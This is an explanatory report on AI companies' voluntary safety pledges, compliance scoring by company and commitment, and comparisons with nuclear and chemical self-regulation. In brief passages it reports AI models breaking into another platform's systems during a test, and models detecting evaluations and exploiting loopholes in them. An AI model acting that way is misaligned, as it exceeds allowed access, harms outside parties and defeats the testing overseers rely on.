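# Compliance data on AI self-regulation, compared with evidence from nuclear power and chemicals

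## What AI companies have promised and what counts as keeping a promise

Self-regulation means rules that companies or their associations set for themselves, without a legal duty to follow them. Chemical manufacturers and nuclear power operators have practised it for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence took it up in earnest in 2023, mostly through voluntary commitments, which are public promises, often brokered by a government, that carry no legal penalty of their own. AI companies have promised to have outsiders test their models, to guard the models against theft and, in the extreme case, to stop building a model whose risks they cannot contain. Compliance means doing what one has committed to do, but people use the word for several different achievements, from signing a document to making the world safer.

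Governments had practical reasons to start with promises. When the Biden administration secured its first set in July 2023, it was still drafting an executive order on AI and hoping for legislation, whereas companies could begin acting on a promise at once. In its preamble, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) calls the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Governments also faced what the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits may leave people exposed. Promises looked like a way to do something while the evidence accumulated.

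Voluntary commitments suited companies too. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that a company under a voluntary scheme can try its own way of meeting a goal and follow one practice across countries with different laws. But they also note that nobody penalises a company that does nothing, that often nobody monitors compliance, and that signing publicly can make a company appear to have acted when it has changed nothing. Bengio and colleagues report that, as of February 2026, most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of the practices into law.

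### The White House commitments of 2023

Most of the compliance data rest on two pledges. The older one consists of eight commitments, which in the White House text of July 2023 come down to the following:

1. Have people inside and outside the company "red-team" its models, that is, attack them on purpose to find dangerous uses and failures, in areas such as biological weapons, hacking and self-replication.
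2. Share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, and that a thief would need in order to run it) against hackers and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes.
5. Develop watermarks or similar tools so that users can recognise AI-generated sound and images.
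6. Publish a report on every significant new model, covering what it can and cannot do, its proper uses and the results of safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and support education about the technology.

Some of these commitments are far easier for an outsider to check than others. An outsider can find out whether a company runs a bounty programme, but almost any firm with a research department could say that it is "advancing AI safety research", part of the seventh commitment. Wang and colleagues found the wording so loose that they had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score any company.

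Companies signed the voluntary commitments in three rounds. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a fact sheet in the online AI policy archive AGORA, lists the seven that signed on 21 July 2023, which included all the best-known American developers of the time. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced eight more on 12 September. Many of these, such as Adobe and Salesforce, were better known for business software than for frontier models. Apple signed last, in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

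The scope of the commitments changed between July and September 2023, which affects how compliance should be measured. In July, the commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this left out every system no more capable than GPT-4. A firm some way behind the leaders could have signed and then released no model in scope for years. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), changed the threshold to the most advanced model that the signing company itself had produced. This covered a trailing firm's next flagship, although a smaller or cheaper model that did not beat the firm's own best still fell outside.

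The September text was looser in other places. Companies now promised to look at dangers such as weapons and hacking "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and to test and share information in ways consistent with their contractual obligations. Neither version had a deadline. The companies said they were making the commitments immediately and intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. A later administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues observe that nobody revoked the commitments.

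### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the other pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies initially agreed to it, including firms from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. On 7 February 2025 the UK government added more names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI.

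| Pledge and date | Companies that joined |
|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| White House, September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| White House, July 2024 | Apple |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu AI |
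| Seoul, February 2025 | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |

Ten companies signed both pledges, six signed only the White House pledge, and ten signed only the Seoul pledge. A compliance rate for one pledge therefore covers a rather different set of firms from a rate for the other.

Each Seoul signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, by the next summit in the series, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists what the framework must contain. A company has to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it chose them and give examples. It also has to describe the safeguards that will keep risk below those thresholds, and what it will do if a model reaches one.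 If no safeguard can keep risk below the thresholds, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This pause commitment goes well beyond anything in the White House list. The company must also assign staff and resources to carrying out the policy and be open about how it does so.

The Seoul signatories may change their approach later if they announce the change and give reasons, so a company that publicly weakens its framework has not obviously broken its promise. They may also withhold commercially sensitive details. The Seoul commitments cover models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, a slightly wider scope than that of the White House commitments of July 2023, which covered only models that exceeded the frontier. The Seoul text also repeats the eight White House commitments almost item by item, as current best practice that every signatory will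 follow.

### Other pledges

Several other pledges come up in discussions of AI self-regulation. G7 leaders issued a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers and 11 guiding principles on 30 October 2023, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. MLex reported that the OECD opened a tool in February 2025 for companies to report what they have done under that code. Canada also has a voluntary code for generative AI, and in 2024 the White House obtained separate commitments against image-based sexual abuse. The EU Code of Practice is backed by a law. Leading American developers made the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities to the Trump administration in September 2026.

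The newest promises are the Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026. King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland that September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, then ran confidential talks on the wording. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the headings of all ten principles, including that "prudence at the frontier is common sense" and that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. It also reports that the principles carry no penalties and that no body checks whether companies follow them.

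It is unclear whether any company signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* (2026) relays a contrary report that no firm had formally signed, in which royal sources spoke of "voluntary support". The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names companies whose staff contributed but does not list signatories. On this evidence, it is safer to describe the principles as a statement that the companies helped to draft and have welcomed.

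### Five things that go by the name of compliance

A company may sign a pledge, publish a policy, carry the policy out, have an outsider confirm that it did so, and reduce harm as a result. People call each of these compliance, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the next. For example, a company can keep a promise of external testing before release in one of these senses but not the next.

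According to both 2023 fact sheets, the companies promised internal and external security testing of AI systems "before their release", partly by independent experts. The full text of the commitment provides for red-teaming, drawing on outside experts, "for all major public releases of new models within scope", but does not specify when the testing happens. Only the July text has a preamble about making products safe before the public gets them. So a company that brought in outside experts a month after launch would have broken the promise in the fact sheet but arguably kept the one in the full text. The commitment also named no common tests or benchmarks, as the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) pointed out within days. At Seoul, companies undertook to assess risks before deploying a model, but to consider the results of outside evaluations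 only "as appropriate".

Companies that signed at Seoul were obliged to publish a safety policy, and many did not. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in the March 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a month after the Paris deadline. The December 2025 edition listed the same twelve, although twenty companies had signed by then. Two of the other eight are hard to classify. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published one for AI that runs on its devices. Even a complete framework may commit a company to very little outside testing, because the Seoul text has companies explain how, "if at all", external actors take part in assessing risk, and a company could meet that clause by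 answering "not at all".

Making a promise and carrying it out need to be counted separately. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their systems before deployment. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to give the institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. This does not show that the three companies refused, or what they did later. But on Politico's account, only one of the four had given access by then, so counting agreements would have overstated compliance.

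Wang and colleagues gave a company the point for external red-teaming if its own public documents showed enough evidence of it. They deliberately excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score. They acknowledge that a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it, which was mostly allowed because only the sixth commitment involves a duty to publish. A score of one rests on the company's word that the testing took place. Third-party verification would require an outside body with access to non-public evidence to check the company's conduct. External testing does not automatically provide this. A tester who had a model for a week may not know whether the company later released a different version, or which other models it never sent out for testing.

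A company could keep every promise it made, and have an inspector confirm it, without making anyone safer. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Still, testing has changed what some companies released. According to the same report, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody has measured how much harm, if any, this prevented. A company that never made the promise can also reduce harm, since it may test its models thoroughly for its own reasons.

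### Free riding and selection effects

Free riding, an idea from the study of other industries, helps in reading any of these figures. It means enjoying a group's reputation without helping to earn it. Sixteen companies could describe themselves as signatories of the White House commitments. External testing costs money and can delay a launch. If a few of the sixteen pay for it and the public comes to trust signatories in general, the rest benefit from that trust without paying, and the careful companies may begin to see less reason to continue. The temptation to free ride grows when outsiders cannot tell careful members from careless ones and when the group cannot expel members. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text contains a procedure for expelling a signatory.

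A poor record does not by itself prove free riding, though. Wang and colleagues point out that some commitments fitted some companies badly, such as when firms that largely do not develop models promised to protect model weights. A company can also fail because it lacks staff or its suppliers will not cooperate. To show free riding, a researcher would need evidence that the company could have kept the promise, chose not to, and still benefited from the group's good reputation.

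The other idea is the selection effect, a difference between members and non-members that existed before the members joined. Suppose that companies which sign a pledge have outsiders test eight of every ten models, and companies which do not sign have them test three. If the signatories were already having eight in ten tested the year before they signed, the pledge did not cause the gap, which reflects only the kind of company that chooses to sign. The bias can also run the other way. Companies with bad records have much to gain from a respectable label, and if many of them join, a pledge that improves their conduct may still look useless when they are compared with companies that stayed out.

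Both the White House and Seoul commitments could be wrongly credited with things companies would have done anyway. METR notes that some developers began publishing safety policies in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul commitments, so those commitments cannot explain all of the policies. Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers founded in 2023, had the six highest scores among the White House signatories. Membership may have helped them, but they are also some of the largest and richest developers, and probably had more safety staff and published research before the forum existed. Separating the two explanations would require knowing what each company did before it joined and what similar companies outside the forum did. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after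 making a commitment, partly to show whether it led to changes they would not otherwise have made, but the White House commitments included no such report.

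## The main views on AI self-regulation and where they part

In September 2026 the leaders of six AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House, a one-page promise of internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". Senator Elizabeth Warren, quoted in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". The promise was a few hours old and had no compliance record, so both were relying on what they already believed about how companies behave. These beliefs fall into roughly four camps, which overlap more than the rhetoric suggests.

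### Voluntary commitments as the better tool for now

One argument for voluntary commitments is that they can keep up with changing technology. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* warns that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could soon become obsolete, and notes that developers have technical knowledge that regulators may lack. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a public promise lets government and industry adjust as the technology changes. He also approves of companies choosing their own auditors, because he thinks a government licensing scheme would bring back rigidity.

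Many in this camp also fear that a law could do harm. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump promised on the day of the signing never to "stifle" AI's growth. It also reports that he portrayed AI development as a race between the United States and China with no "second place". On that view, a rule that slows American developers but not Chinese ones could make the United States lose the race without making anyone safer.

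Self-regulation works only if companies keep their promises, so its defenders need a reason to expect that they will. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave two reasons in a post of 13 September 2026, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He argued that a company whose product enables a damaging cyberattack faces enormous product-liability claims, and that customers already punish companies whose models behave unpredictably. He cited the Hugging Face episode, in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of a platform for open-source AI during an internal test. After that, Sacks wrote, it was "simply good business" for the leading developers to give up some power for reliability. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also made the commercial argument, saying "Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu,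 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump told reporters that the companies were "at stake" if something went wrong and would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

Defenders also point to existing laws. Trump said that the Justice Department and the FBI supply regulation "automatically", AP reported. Londoño argues more specifically that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, may be able to take a company to court for breaking a public promise, even one it made voluntarily.

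Londoño acknowledges that a new developer that never signed the Joint Commitment would break no promise by ignoring the standard. Londoño also acknowledges that nobody has defined "robust" internal controls or settled whether a clean audit protects a company from legal action. Londoño worries most that this vagueness lets the executive branch punish companies more or less as it likes. Most critics of the commitment instead fear that the government will do nothing.

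Not all company leaders belong in this camp, even among those who signed, so a signature is poor evidence that the signer thinks promises are enough. Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have played down fears of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products, according to AP. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also signed, but he told reporters that the pact was only "a start", as Basu reports. Two weeks earlier, Amodei had called for regulation of every American frontier developer, including compulsory third-party audits, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had said they agreed, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

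Both sides cite the speed of AI development. Londoño wants flexible promises because the technology moves fast. David Robinson, until recently a leader on OpenAI's safety team, thinks the same speed makes it more dangerous to leave companies so much freedom. In the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026), he called the voluntary approach "no substitute for hard law" and observed that only weeks now separate one generation of models from the next.

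### Promises without penalties

Critics mostly accept that companies have some reason to be careful, but doubt that it is strong enough. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told AP that a race between developers drives unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the public. A company that delays a model for more testing loses customers and bears that whole loss itself. If it skips the tests, it keeps the gain when nothing goes wrong, but much of the damage falls on strangers when something does. Product liability makes companies responsible for some of that damage but not all of it, since victims have to trace the harm to a company that can afford to pay.

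In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investment for security risks, applied this reasoning to the Joint Commitment. The official wrote that nothing in the commitment changes the companies' commercial incentives to keep developing more advanced AI. CFIUS's own agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

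The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long campaigned on catastrophic risks from AI, thinks competition is already weakening companies' safety promises. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain red lines. Its reviewers think the retreat has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Pause pledges are clearly vulnerable to competition, because a company that stops alone lets its rivals overtake it, and once one company loosens its pledge the others have less reason to keep theirs. The institute is not a neutral judge, though. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns about advanced AI, and that the French developer Mistral, which received a failing grade, accused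 the institute of penalising companies that release their models openly.

Critics in Congress also complain that companies' promises can stall legislation. Axios' *Capitol Hill eyes AI commitments skeptically* (2023), written days after the first White House commitments, describes a pattern from the years of argument over social media. Lawmakers would propose a bill, technology companies would quickly make a new promise to show that they could regulate themselves, and the bill would die. If that is right, a promise can do harm even when the company keeps it, by displacing a stronger law. According to Common Dreams, Representative Yvette Clarke complained in 2026 of "more promises made and broken in secret". Her complaint adds the worry that outsiders would not know when a company broke a promise.

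### Why industry codes attract free riders

Michael Lenox, a management scholar, explains in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003) how an industry can fail to earn a good reputation even when every company in it would benefit from one. Lenox was writing about pollution and drew mainly on studies of chemical manufacturers, but the reasoning should apply to any industry whose conduct is hard for outsiders to observe.

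A factory owner who pollutes a river does not pay for the damage to fisheries downstream, and an owner who cleans up anyway takes on costs that rivals avoid. Boycotts, lawsuits, protests and the threat of regulation make pollution expensive for the polluter. If outsiders could tell clean companies from dirty ones, each company would clean up to escape this pressure, without an industry code. Usually they cannot, so they target the largest and most visible company or blame the whole industry. After the 1984 accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, the share prices of other chemical companies also fell. Lenox calls this shared standing a "reputation commons", by analogy with a common pasture, and it invites free riding.

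Companies can respond by writing a code together, but they have few ways to enforce it. Lenox notes that New England lobstermen have cut the buoys from the traps of neighbours who overfished, and that the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean ostracised cheats. Modern companies cannot legally destroy a competitor's property, and antitrust law stops them from jointly boycotting it. A company can stay out of the programme, or leave when the rules become inconvenient, and still benefit from the reputation that other companies' efforts build.

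The companies that do join may be the wrong ones. Membership works as a kind of insurance, since after an accident a member can tell a court that it followed the industry's standard practices. This protection is worth most to the companies likeliest to have an accident. If nobody screens the applicants, careless companies will join in order to hide among careful ones, which economists call adverse selection. Once inside, every member has less reason to spend money on safety, which they call moral hazard. Lenox ends up with four kinds of company:

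| | Joins the programme | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Regulates itself | Leader | Loner |
| Does not regulate itself | Laggard | Free rider |

Lenox uses "free rider" only for companies outside the programme, although laggards within it also benefit from a reputation they did not help to earn. Leaders tend to be large companies with the most to lose if the programme collapses, so they keep contributing even though others do not.

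Londoño argues for the Joint Commitment partly on the grounds that audits would help courts tell recklessness from a true accident. This benefit is very close to the insurance that Lenox describes, and it would appeal most to companies with reason to fear a court. Sacks's description of Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly at the frontier is more encouraging. If it is accurate, each company has a large stake in the industry's reputation, as the leading companies in Lenox's theory do. But they are also each other's closest competitors, so either would lose a lot of ground by holding back alone.

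### Conditions under which self-regulation can work

Lenox thinks industry codes can succeed. He expects them to do better when the industry group monitors its members and expels those that don't comply. He counts safety regulation in nuclear power among the successes, citing the scholar Joseph Rees.

In Rees's account, self-regulation in American nuclear power depended on three conditions working together. Operators shared a reputation, so an accident at one company's plant threatened them all. Their peers inspected them strictly through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. There was also a government regulator in the background. The shared reputation gave companies a reason to watch each other, and the inspections gave them a way to do it, but a stubborn company might have ignored the inspectors if it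 had no regulator to fear.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, extend this reasoning to AI. They regard industry consortia as key to improving safety in both aviation and nuclear power, and draw four lessons from each industry. In their view, bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum could use the companies' own expertise and money to address new risks without overburdening them. They address five recommendations to industry consortia and two to national regulators, so they evidently do not expect companies to manage alone.

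Lenox and Rees disagree about how much peer pressure can do. Lenox places Rees among the scholars who think new norms and values can change what companies want, so that they comply without formal punishment. Lenox doubts this because informal pressure did not keep poor performers out of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, in the early 1990s. If Rees is right, regular meetings between AI companies' safety teams might achieve a good deal, but on Lenox's view they will achieve little until the group can expel a member.

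AI companies only partly meet Rees's conditions. They may well share a reputation, since 73 per cent of respondents in a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported by Outlook India, worried that developers had taken too few steps against serious harm. But the Joint Commitment does not include peer inspection. Each company works with its own auditor, and the signatories meet to discuss best practices. The threat of regulation is also weak. The signatories say only that it "may make sense" to turn the commitment's steps into law over time, and Trump has promised not to restrict development.

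### A record too thin for a verdict

Wang and colleagues (2025) do not favor either voluntary commitments or laws. They note that many policies of both kinds are very recent and that "little evidence exists" on the strengths or weaknesses of either. Their own scores for the companies that signed the White House commitments cannot settle the question, because a company that scored zero may have acted without disclosing it. More scoring of this kind would leave the same doubt, so outsiders need evidence they can check.

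They therefore want better commitments first. Each commitment should name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. It should also suit the company's place in the supply chain, as a builder of models or mainly a user of them, and let the public verify what the company did. One objection is that disclosure about security can help thieves. Wang and colleagues partly accept this but reply that at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of their indicators on protecting model weights, which suggests that the others could reveal more without harm.

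Lenox's theory gives another reason to want disclosure, because it implies that better data might improve companies' conduct. If a government publishes reliable data on each company, outsiders can judge each one separately, and a careful company can profit from its own care. Lenox's example is the Toxics Release Inventory, a US government database of toxic emissions from individual manufacturing facilities.

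However, disclosure may be a weaker remedy for AI than for factories. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI. In one, trade secrecy hides how a statistical tool used in court sentencing works, and forcing the owner to publish the method would remove much of that obstacle. Recent frontier models can recognise when they are being tested, so even full access to their weights and training logs may not reveal how they will act in use. Rost was the only person to rate the six cases and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. The pattern also concerns how models behave more than how companies do. An inspector could still establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, even if the results were hard to interpret.

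Waiting for evidence also has a political drawback, because the voluntary arrangement stays in place while researchers collect data. People who watched social media bills fail will suspect that some companies prefer the delay.

### Where the views are compatible

Londoño's approach to enforcement depends on the disclosure that Wang and colleagues ask for, because the FTC cannot punish a broken promise that nobody has noticed. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has warned against the "reactive, restrictive" regulation that he believes was imposed on nuclear power, yet he defended his company's support for a Californian transparency law by comparing disclosure to the labels on food and medicine. Someone can also welcome voluntary commitments while wanting legislation to follow. Axios reported that Senator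 Richard Blumenthal called the 2023 White House commitments "a sound start" and said in the same message that they were insufficient without new laws.

RAND, a research institute, studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear power and chemicals. It sees competitive pressure as a reason to doubt self-regulation, but warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out.

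Two disagreements remain. Sacks thinks commercial pressure, on balance, makes companies more careful, while Pascal thinks it makes them less careful. People also disagree about what governments should do while the evidence is incomplete. Londoño would let companies proceed under their promises, whereas Warren would not trust them to regulate themselves in the meantime. Evidence bears directly on the first disagreement but can only narrow the second, which is partly about which mistake a person would rather risk.

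### Four factual questions

The Future of Life Institute thinks AI companies often fail to keep their promises, and Cumming (2025) announced an earlier edition of its index in those terms in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. A high rate of compliance, confirmed by inspectors with access to internal records, would count against the institute and the critics in Congress, while a low rate among companies that plainly could have complied would count against Trump and Sacks. Rees's readers would want to know whether groups with peer inspection did better than groups without it. A low score based only on what companies chose to publish should not change anyone's view much, for the reason Wang and colleagues give.

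Whether companies keep promises that reduce their profits matters more than the overall compliance rate, because a company may keep nine easy promises and break the one that would lose it money. Pascal and the institute would have to reconsider if companies repeatedly held back profitable models because of their commitments while rivals went ahead. Sacks and Londoño would have to reconsider if companies rewrote their commitments whenever a rival caught up. A single delay is weak evidence for either side, since a company may postpone a launch because the product does not work.

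Companies that sign a pledge may already differ from those that don't, so testing whether it changes conduct requires comparing signatories with similar outsiders before and after signing. If the signatories adopted new practices and the outsiders did not, critics would have to concede that a promise without penalties can work. If both groups carried on as before, a government could no longer credit the pledge with the signatories' good behaviour. That result would fit Sacks's argument that liability and customers make companies careful whether or not they sign, but it would be awkward for Trump, who presents the Joint Commitment as an achievement. Lenox's theory predicts a worse result, in which careless companies sign in disproportionate numbers and then improve no faster than the rest.

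Londoño expects audits to work even when companies choose the auditor, but would have to reconsider if such auditors rarely reported serious faults that independent inspectors later found. Lenox expects little improvement until a group can expel its members, so a programme that raised standards through peer pressure alone would be evidence against his view and for Rees's. Critics in Congress favour law, and would have to reconsider if legal penalties led companies to hide problems or to keep following outdated rules because inspectors checked for them. If penalties raised compliance without these effects, the case for relying on promises would be much weaker, because flexibility would no longer be a reason to do without penalties.

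## How many signed commitments were kept

Researchers have counted compliance with both main government-brokered pledges, but the results depend heavily on the counting rule. For the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues scored every signatory on 30 yes-or-no indicators, and the average company showed public evidence for slightly more than half of them. For the Seoul commitments, most counts measure only whether a company has published a safety framework, and 12 of the 20 signatories had done so by December 2025.

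### How the White House scoring worked

Wang and colleagues gathered what the sixteen signatories had published about themselves up to 31 December 2024. They started with technical reports, safety policies and model cards (short documents describing what a model can do and how people should use it). To find anything they had missed, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, what each company had done since the start of 2023 that might satisfy each indicator, and checked the pages it returned. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

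Each indicator reproduces a phrase from the commitments and is worth one point. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people scoring at random would agree about half the time on yes-or-no questions with roughly as many yeses as noes. The whole team settled the other 117 scores by discussion. It attributes the disagreements mainly to vague wording in the commitments and uneven detail in the companies' documents. One point changes a company's score by 3.3 percentage points, so small gaps between companies mean little.

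### Scores by company

The last column shows the points that a company received because a whole commitment did not apply to it.

| Company | Points out of 30 | Score | Points for commitments that did not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% | 0 |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% | 4 |
| Google | 23 | 77% | 0 |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% | 0 |
| Amazon | 20 | 67% | 0 |
| Meta | 20 | 67% | 0 |
| IBM | 16 | 53% | 4 |
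| Nvidia | 15 | 50% | 4 |
| Salesforce | 15 | 50% | 4 |
| Palantir | 14 | 47% | 7 |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% | 4 |
| Scale AI | 12 | 40% | 4 |
| Adobe | 11 | 37% | 0 |
| Inflection | 11 | 37% | 4 |
| Stability AI | 11 | 37% | 0 |
| Apple | 4 | 13% | 0 |

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent. It lost points for not documenting a programme to detect insider threats, the limitations and appropriate uses of o1, or a trust and safety team with real authority. Like every other company, it also missed the point for helping citizens to understand AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but Wang and colleagues judged that the fund covered only what AI can do, while the commitment also mentions the technology's nature, limitations and impact.

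Apple came last with 13.3 per cent. It had signed only five months before the cut-off, while every other company had more than fifteen months to act and report publicly on what it did.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 per cent and the ten other companies 40.7 per cent. The scoring creates a little of this gap. One indicator gives a point for sharing non-public information with other companies, and another gives a point for belonging to a forum that shares sensitive information about risks. All six members earned both points by belonging to the Forum. Without those two indicators, the averages would be about 73 and 42 per cent, and the gap would shrink from about 34 percentage points to about 30.

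Companies that signed early, in July 2023, also did better, averaging 69.0 per cent against 44.6 per cent for those that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. However, six of the seven July signatories are forum members, and the seventh, Inflection, scored only 37 per cent. With only one early signatory outside the forum, the data can hardly distinguish the effect of signing early from that of belonging to the forum.

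### Scores by commitment

| Commitment | Share of possible points | Companies with full marks | Companies with no points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 | 5 |
| Reporting of weaknesses by outsiders | 34% | 3 | 8 |
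| Security of model weights | 23% | 1 | 10 |

The companies' average score was 53 per cent, but they earned full marks on 24 of their 128 commitments (eight for each of 16 companies), or 19 per cent. Nine of those 24 commitments did not apply to the company concerned. Without them, the figure is 15 of 119, or 13 per cent. Requiring full marks is a harsh test, because one missing document is enough to fail a commitment with seven indicators, but the results show how much the measured compliance rate depends on whether partly kept commitments earn credit.

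Wang and colleagues scored one commitment more strictly than it was worded. The companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who find weaknesses, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Wang and colleagues made these two separate indicators, so Google, which had extended an existing programme to cover generative AI, earned one point out of two. Eight of the sixteen companies did at least one of the two things, so half kept the promise as worded, compared with the 34 per cent in the table. Counting all eight as compliant would raise the number of fully kept promises from 15 to 20 out of 119, or 17 per cent.

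The public reporting scores are the most informative, because this is the only commitment under which companies had to publish a document. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues note they have a market incentive to do anyway. Fifteen listed inappropriate uses. Only five reported safety evaluations for severe dangers such as biological weapons or child abuse, and only five reported the results of the adversarial tests they had used to judge whether a model was fit for release. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to do both. The 64 per cent average therefore combines nearly perfect scores on disclosures that help sell a product with low scores on those that might put customers off.

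Information sharing shows a similar split. All sixteen companies earned the point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute examine their models directly. Selling AI to federal agencies or testifying to Congress did not count.

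The red-teaming scores depended on how fully a company described its tests. Salesforce carried out 19 internal exercises and two external ones, but earned nothing because it did not say enough about what they covered or how it organised them. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in one event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. These scores are unlikely to reflect how thoroughly the five companies tested their models.

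Some of the scorers' decisions are also open to question. They denied Amazon the point for external red-teaming because they found no relevant evidence, yet they noted under another indicator that Amazon's technical report mentions it. They denied Google and Meta the point for covering every listed risk because neither company had shown that it tested the effects of tool use. They gave Anthropic that point, although their stated reason mentions only national security, weapons, and trust and safety. Changing any one of these scores would barely affect the ranking, but the decisions show that yes-or-no scoring involves a good deal of judgement.

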